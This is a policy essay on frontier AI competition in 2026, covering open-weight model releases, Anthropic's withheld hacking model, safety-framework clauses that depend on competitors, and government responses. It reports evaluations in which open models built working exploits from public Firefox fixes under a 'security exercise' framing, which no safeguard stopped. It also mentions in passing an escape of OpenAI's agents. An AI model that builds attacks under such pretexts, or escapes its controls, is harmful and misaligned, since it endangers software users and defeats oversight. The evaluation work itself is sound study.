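The public is also more likely to hear about problems at some companies than at others. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies with a published whistleblowing policy, though the reviewers had already complained in July that OpenAI's record did not match its policy. Outside evaluators have also been in contact with staff at both companies. The reviewers found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but this is poor evidence of honesty, because a company with no clear channel for complaints and few outside observers could go a long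 time without a case becoming public.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Followers can affect how careful leaders are, as the racing models predict, and some leaders have written this into their frameworks. The table gives the wording that Stelling and colleagues quote.

| Company | Clause that depends on others | History |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Allows "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify a release | In version 3.0 of its framework, but not in version 2.0 |
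| Anthropic | If rivals lack equivalent safeguards and its own added risk is small, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | In version 2.2, May 2025; replaced in February 2026 |
| Meta | Its threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | In the framework assessed in 2025 |

OpenAI has something similar. One of the index's reviewers wrote that its updated framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors".

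Anthropic went further than the old clause in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed the promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The index describes the replacement as a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its reasons with earlier, unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. One reviewer for the index wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

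There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already download a model that helps with an attack, blocking the same help in a closed model prevents little harm and may send customers to the less careful company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. This argument is often right for a single release considered in isolation.

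This reasoning becomes a problem when every company follows it. If each one releases a model 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, seven releases in a row would nearly double the accepted risk (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though no company took a step it thought was large.

Google DeepMind judges some dangerous capabilities against what "widely available" models can do. When a follower publishes capable weights with weak safeguards, those capabilities become widely available, which gives any leader with such a standard a reason to relax its own precautions, even if the follower didn't intend this. The release then adds to the risk both through what people do with the model and through any precautions the leaders relax in response.

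But pressure from followers doesn't explain every weakened safety commitment. xAI and Google DeepMind made the following changes without mentioning a competitor. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind used to say that it would update the case for a model's safety as it learned more, and now says that it may do so "if deemed necessary". It also replaced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates".

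Companies can avoid part of the drift by comparing their models with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so carelessly released models do not shift the baseline. OpenAI could still respond to a rival by lowering the safeguards it requires above the threshold, but it could not use the rival's model to argue that its own was no longer dangerous.

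## April 2026 onward: withheld models and the time to prepare

Some followers will keep releasing capable models with weak safeguards, so everyone else will have to decide how to use the months before each release. In April 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that governments should use that time to build defences rather than try to stop the spread for good. A year later Anthropic became the first to test the idea on a large scale, when it withheld a model that was unusually good at hacking.

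### Toner's case for buying time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, that some malicious people will certainly try, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She rejects only their conclusion that the world must keep models with these capabilities out of wide circulation indefinitely.

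Toner's reason is that any fixed capability gets cheaper over time, so a government trying to keep it from criminals has to watch more people every year. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective.

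Toner calls preparation time an "adaptation buffer". In her version it can begin before any model has the capability, once tests make clear that it is coming. Better forecasting and delay both lengthen the buffer, so she supports some measures that her title seems to reject, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. She also sees a use for export controls on chips, which can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement but might limit how many developers can build the largest clusters.

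She doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances very fast, several dangers could arrive together. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare. Power and water companies might need longer to overhaul their security than the buffer allows. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

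Toner suspects the dispute is partly about words. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

### What adaptation consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already sorted the possible defences by where they act in a sequence of five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Refusal training and limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation means acting on the last three, given that the first two happen.

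The table shows the three kinds of adaptation, with hacking examples from Bernardi and colleagues and biological examples from Toner. Toner's examples are sorted into the same three kinds, and she offers them as a sketch, noting that she is not a biosecurity expert.

| Kind | Aim | Attack on critical infrastructure | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or less attractive | Better detection of intruders, international agreements on justice | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
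| Defence | Make an attempt less likely to succeed | AI-assisted security, networks for sharing information | Stocks of protective equipment, drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Spare capacity, rapid repair, compensation | Disease monitoring, fast production of vaccines |

Adaptation preserves a model's useful applications. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on disease. Adaptation also helps when a safeguard fails or a developer never adds one. Bernardi and colleagues compare controls on models to cutting emissions, and adaptation to coping with the warming that happens anyway. About 27% of climate finance goes to coping with warming. The researchers think work on advanced AI has concentrated too heavily on controls, though they want adaptation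 to complement rather than replace them.

Society adapts to some dangers on its own, but planning usually helps. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people became more careful and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Those changes had decades to take effect, and a few months leaves much less time to adapt.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that states should treat the most dangerous AI capabilities somewhat as they treat the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. This is meant to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. The paper proposes a separate policy of deterrence for the great powers.

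Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, and protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. States would also give AI companies reasons to detect and block malicious users, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues think even rival countries could cooperate on this, because all of them have an interest in disarming terrorists.

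The argument is hard to dismiss where one attack could kill millions, because societies usually adapt by trial and error and can't withstand many errors of that size. But the second lever protects only weights that their owner wants to protect. Z.ai and Moonshot published theirs, which made the third lever ineffective for those models too. Chip controls might at best reduce the number of developers able to do the same.

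### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Fasano and colleagues, who work for the company, describe it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to acquire the ability, so it kept this one off general sale and gave it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The developer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that the two have worked with companies, foundations, governments and NGOs across the technology industry.

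Mozilla has published some of the clearest results. It had been scanning its Firefox browser with Anthropic's models since February, and work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from that round. According to Mozilla's totals, cited in CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate.

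Some of the jump from 22 to 271 probably reflects what Mozilla's engineers had learned in the meantime, rather than the new model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to better models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms.

By Anthropic's count, defenders across Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure covers vulnerabilities found, whether or not they were fixed, and a fix protects only the people who install it. Firefox is also a favourable case because Mozilla controls the code, employs security engineers and can send updates straight to its users. A water company running 15-year-old equipment from a supplier that has since closed has none of these advantages, and Toner and Hendrycks both worry about this sort of target.

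Governments moved more slowly than Mozilla. On 22 June, eleven weeks into the trial, leaders from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure the risk were holding up preparations. The UK AI Security Institute pointed organisations to the national cybersecurity agency's advice to put basic protections in place and use AI for defence.

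### How long the head start lasted

In October, Lee and Barry estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. A lag of that length starting on 7 April would end between 7 October and 7 November.

This sum treats Mythos Preview as an ordinary step forward, which it wasn't. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks and puts the model around seven months ahead of the trend. If followers had simply kept their usual distance behind the old trend, they would have needed those seven months as well:

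April 2026 + 7 months + 6 to 7 months = May or June 2027.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Mythos Preview. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security holes, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it came behind both at building attacks. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for the withheld Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that comparable models "have now arrived".

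GLM-5.3 did less well on other tests. Lee and Barry's index puts the model, released in August, six to seven months behind, at the level of January or February, and therefore below Mythos Preview. The security research firm Irregular set it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). By the end of August, then, an open-weight model had roughly caught up at building individual attacks, but probably not at running a whole operation.

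The evidence for November is stronger. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about seven months after Mythos Preview, comparable to Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two, on one of the institute's new simulated networks, which had ordinary protections such as real-time antivirus software. Ten attempts are far too few to show which model is better, but the results suggest that anyone could now download a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic had in June, and so presumably as capable as the one it had in April.

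Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Yet Moonshot had said that it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls that account unusually frank for a product launch. Either the reduction made little difference to attacks on whole networks, or the version Moonshot kept was even stronger.

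Defenders had between five and seven months to prepare, depending on the kind of attack. The simple calculation proved more accurate than the one that adjusted for the size of the jump in capability.

It is harder to tell how much damage followed. Blanco reports Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, and it is evidence against predictions of disaster within weeks. But a month is a short time, and victims of break-ins rarely learn which model the attacker used. Some attacks may also have failed because Glasswing's members had fixed vulnerabilities over the summer, so preparation may partly explain the lack of publicly attributed attacks.

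### From published fix to working attack

Fixing a security flaw can help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so a fix appears in the public code before users receive the update that contains it. In the meantime, anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people still running the old version. Security engineers call this interval the patch gap. It used to matter less because few people had the skill and patience to exploit it in time.

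Anthropic had shown that a closed model, Mythos Preview, could turn software fixes into working attacks. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built eight attacks on its own. It built eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an attacker could do the same with a model that anyone can download. With colleagues at Epoch AI, they acted as an unsophisticated hacker with a limited budget. For each Firefox release, they gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours in an offline copy of the real environment. An attack counted as a success if opening a web page was enough for the attacker to obtain a file from the visitor's computer.

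GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

The $1,000 figure excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent a total of more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that, though only once. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished vulnerability. The team reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder.

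Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of compute. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out days later. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Software makers' speed in releasing fixes now matters more than it did. Firefox and Chrome both ship updates weekly. If a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and goes out with the next release, an attacker who needs 12 hours to develop an exploit has an average of about three days to use it before that release. One who needs 48 hours has a little under two days. In practice, attackers can have longer because fixes may wait in a test version first and users do not all update at once.

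Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them out of test versions faster. They also suggest not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the holes. Finding holes early, as Glasswing does, helps only if the updates also arrive quickly. A programme that finds thousands of holes leads to thousands of fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue to a hole they can exploit until users install the update.

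### Why biology is slower to defend

A software company can sometimes write a fix in a day and deliver it to millions of computers in a week. Medicine can't respond that quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months, a record, to go from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and billions of people then had to receive them. Researchers can't start on a vaccine for a specific engineered virus until they know what the virus is.

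Most of the useful work against a biological attack has to be done beforehand and can't depend on knowing the attack's details. Protective equipment and outbreak monitoring work against many diseases. Screening DNA orders could stop some attempts at the start. A universal flu vaccine or a drug that works against many kinds of virus would be better still, but scientists have been trying to develop both for years. If followers trail the leading firms by half a year in biology, as they do in hacking, a government that starts preparing when the first dangerous model appears won't have enough time.

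Having the better model also helps a defender less in biology than in hacking, as Pilz and colleagues warned in 2023. But a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and can't retry ten times at $42 an attempt.

Toner thought in April 2025 that the time to prepare had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Her evidence included a document in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of that kind. An experiment can test whether they were.

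### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues published the most direct test in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus.

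Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without AI. The models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Many earlier warnings rested on written tests, in which models scored as well as experts or better. The trial is good evidence that answering questions about laboratory work is very different from being able to do it. Skills such as manual technique and recognizing when a culture looks wrong are hard to learn from text.

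The result is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap just small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6.

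The trial also doesn't show how much later models would help. Participants did the work in the summer of 2025, before the jump in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview. Models may or may not have made a similar jump in practical biology, and the null result isn't evidence either way. The trial didn't test people who already had some training, and a model might give them the one piece they were missing.

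About six months passed between the end of the laboratory work and publication, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. If the next trial finds a large effect and takes as long to publish, people may already be able to download a model that produces that effect. Developers could avoid much of this problem by running such trials before release.

### Resilience against extraordinary controls

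The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should make resilience the centre of AI policy and avoid drastic measures such as licences for building powerful models or bans on open weights. They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that keeping it from well-funded groups would take unprecedented international cooperation.

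Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nonproliferation could make the world less safe. If only a few companies may build advanced models, most software will depend on those models, and one flaw could affect all of it. Fewer outsiders could study the models for dangers. And a policy that relies on nobody else having the capability fails completely once someone leaks a model's weights. They would put defences at the targets of attacks. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, whereas a model asked for a persuasive email can't detect what the sender intends. On biology, they argue that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not a terrorist had help from AI.

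The events of 2026 support their view on feasibility. Although Anthropic guarded its model, two followers came close to or matched it within seven months. Mozilla's results also fit their expectation that automated searches for security holes tend to favour defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on timing. They expect AI to change society over decades, largely because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. But slow adoption hurts defenders more than attackers, as Henry Papadatos argued about hospitals and ransomware gangs. Slower institutions therefore benefit more from a delay in the spread of a capability.

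Biology is the other weak point. Controls on materials work whether or not attackers use AI, but only if they are strict enough for the number of people who might try, and AI could increase that number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. Until that changes, relying on resilience means relying on defences that mostly don't exist yet. A temporary limit on the most dangerous biological capabilities seems justified until those defences are built, a view closer to Toner's position than to either side's slogan.

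Glasswing required no licence or treaty, so it was hardly an extraordinary control. But it depended on the first company with the capability being willing to wait. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If Z.ai had been first and had done the same, Mozilla would have had two weeks to prepare instead of five months.

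## July to December 2026: bans, testing, chip controls and proposals to slow down

In July 2026 American officials and companies began to argue over whether governments should have a say in when AI companies release their models. Companies had made these decisions themselves, including how long Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and when Z.ai and Moonshot published their weights. The argument began with Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July and planned to let anyone download.

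On 20 July Axios reported that K3 had revived attempts within the Trump administration to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) says parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans. Most of the options fell short of a prohibition. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentions procurement limits and official security warnings. In 2025, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had also considered using its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a licence to access a listed developer's models. Lawfare reports that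 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Much of the industry objected within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

The signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because it can fail or be broken into without outsiders noticing. They say researchers everywhere can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and build protections. They expect open weights to keep prices down through competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers.

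They concede that developers lose control of a model's weights after releasing them and that altered copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban because defenders need models about as good as the attackers'.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless as a safety measure, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

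Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. The threat would be the same whether or not that government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

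He also rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, where defences take years. He wants tests to settle the matter.

The letter's point about defenders is weaker than it looks, because Project Glasswing gave defenders a strong model without publishing it, and Mozilla used it to fix hundreds of security holes. But Anthropic chose who took part. A small hospital or a foreign water company that is not on anyone's list of trusted partners may have only open-weight models to use.

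### Whose interests, and whose power

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei accepted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his aim. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, distrusts everyone's motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Replit, a software company that signed the letter, builds its services on other companies' models and prefers cheap ones. OpenAI may fear letting the government decide which models a company can offer.

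OpenAI and Google both signed even though they sell closed models, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that incumbents use safety to shut out open models. Anthropic opposes the ban, although the measures it supports would also hold back its Chinese competitors. A company's self-interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Dean Ball of OpenAI called open weights "inherently decelerationist", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argues that developers will invest less in frontier models if somebody else gives similar ones away, and he expects a world of mostly open weights to end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The article argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models. If Ball is right about investment, people who want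 AI to slow down might see that as a reason to favour open weights.

Events in 2026 supported the argument about concentrated power, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a model that a hospital had downloaded and was running on its own machines.

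Outside evaluators also need the developer's permission to test a closed model, which they don't need when the weights are published. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release. British officials feared that companies were falling into line with American protectionism.

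Both sides fear concentrated power, but the signatories worry about a few companies, while Amodei worries most about an authoritarian state with the strongest model. Open weights partly address the first concern. They let people keep a model they already have, but don't give them the means to build the next one, which the company can decide not to release. Open weights do little about the second concern, since an army can download a public model and still train a better one in private.

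### Bans on use

A ban on using Chinese models would affect weights only after they were published, and even then it would be hard to enforce. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to police. Officials can't easily detect a copy of Kimi K3 on somebody's own server, though they can see a cloud company that rents out access to it.

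Liability or Entity List restrictions would therefore affect large, law-abiding companies but not criminals. Some of those companies use the models for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. Moonshot could still train and publish models, and a ban on use would not prevent independent re-creation, distillation or theft.

Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push governments, universities and small companies towards Chinese models. Most of them will never be able to train a frontier model, so they will build on whatever they can download.

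In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. Developers of closed models could also sell American open-weight laboratories the right to distil those models. Hedlin expects negotiations with China to go better if both countries have strong open-weight models, because each would then be giving up something comparable.

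A safer American model would not remove a less safe Chinese one from the internet, so an attacker could still use the Chinese one. Hedlin's plan would help with misuse mainly if it produced safeguards that survive retraining and other developers adopted them. The stronger argument for the plan is that it would help keep ordinary users and influence in negotiations.

In early August, Axios described the question of Chinese open models as far from resolved. That autumn, the US government acted on distillation and chips instead.

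### Testing before release

Testing before release is particularly useful for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them once people have the files. The White House's new testing framework leaves these models out. President Trump ordered the framework in June, and officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

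The government gets 30 days to review a model before launch. During that time the company must limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

Participation is voluntary, but executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a problem came to light later. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expects the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most. Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

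Chinese developers have no reason to volunteer. The framework relies on companies that want the government's favor, and as one person familiar with the talks told Axios, "China doesn't care about that." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could even help Chinese open-source companies.

In early December, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best public closed one. If the review made closed developers wait an extra 30 days and open ones didn't have to wait, that lag would shrink to roughly two months. The leading firms' private models would be just as capable, and the government would have 30 days' notice of new capabilities. But the firms' customers, including those who defend networks, would lose about a third of their head start.

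Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to excuse open models from reducing foreseeable risks. Amodei's similar proposal would cover the most capable models, whatever their origin, and exempt the weaker ones that start-ups and universities make. That seems the better rule, since the danger comes from what a model can do.

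It would still need cooperation from China, as Amodei acknowledges. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service before the weights came out. They could warn people about what they found but had no power to delay the release. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and does nothing to prevent theft.

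### Which developers the rules reach

EU law and US state laws treat open models differently than the White House does. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has no exception for open-weight models and imposes its heaviest duties only on large companies.

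| Rule | Developers it reaches | Open-weight models | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Makers of the strongest closed American models, if they volunteer | Outside the framework | Mostly outside, because their models are less advanced |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Fewer documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Simpler ways to comply, but no exemption from the systemic-risk duties |
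| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same duties as closed models | Only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on California's law.

These thresholds spare small companies much paperwork, but they also miss some capable followers. DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of what would trigger California's heaviest duties. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) judged that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

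Smaller developers complained instead that they couldn't read the White House framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. As of 10 September it still hadn't, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

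This is better evidence of an advantage for incumbents than anything in the dispute over Anthropic's motives. A company can't prepare for a standard it may have to meet next year if only its largest competitors have seen it. Those competitors also carry the burden of the review, so the framework doesn't favour them in every way.

Representative Lori Trahan wants oversight of frontier AI to be more open. She co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give that oversight to a civilian-led federal system. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quotes her objection to oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week as the executive order and a draft bill from Trahan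 and Representative Jay Obernolte.

### The advisory on distillation

The White House tried to treat open weights as a separate issue from how some developers produce them. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The companies behind the open letter similarly defended distillation as an ordinary technique but wanted targeted laws against unlawful extraction.

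On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reports that the models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

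An advisory bans nothing. It recommends defences to American companies, which then have to apply them.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did list targets and methods, but outsiders can't check the claim from that list.

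The agencies' strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Billions of tokens are plenty for the last stages of training, but the main stage takes trillions, and a company needs compute and engineers for that stage no matter how much it takes from Claude.

Defences against distillation can still delay a follower. Z.ai missed a planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is some evidence that distillation matters to flagship models as well as small ones, but it comes from a single anonymous source, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

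Such defences don't stop a developer from working out a method for itself, and they have no effect on weights that are already public. A follower can also switch to another company's model, as Chinese developers did when they turned to Gemini, so the defences work best if every leading developer adopts them.

### Chips in other countries

Export controls are the main tool against the independent re-creation of frontier capabilities, which requires compute. For years Chinese companies could get around limits on importing advanced Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of this rented compute by requiring licences.

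Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

A follower's average lag grows when it releases models less often, because it falls another day behind every day until its next release. Suppose Moonshot releases a model two months behind the frontier and waits six months before the next one. Its lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. If it waits a year instead, its lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Defenders would gain about three months on average from that one company, or more if less compute also made each new model weaker. Other followers could reduce that gain by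 releasing models in the meantime.

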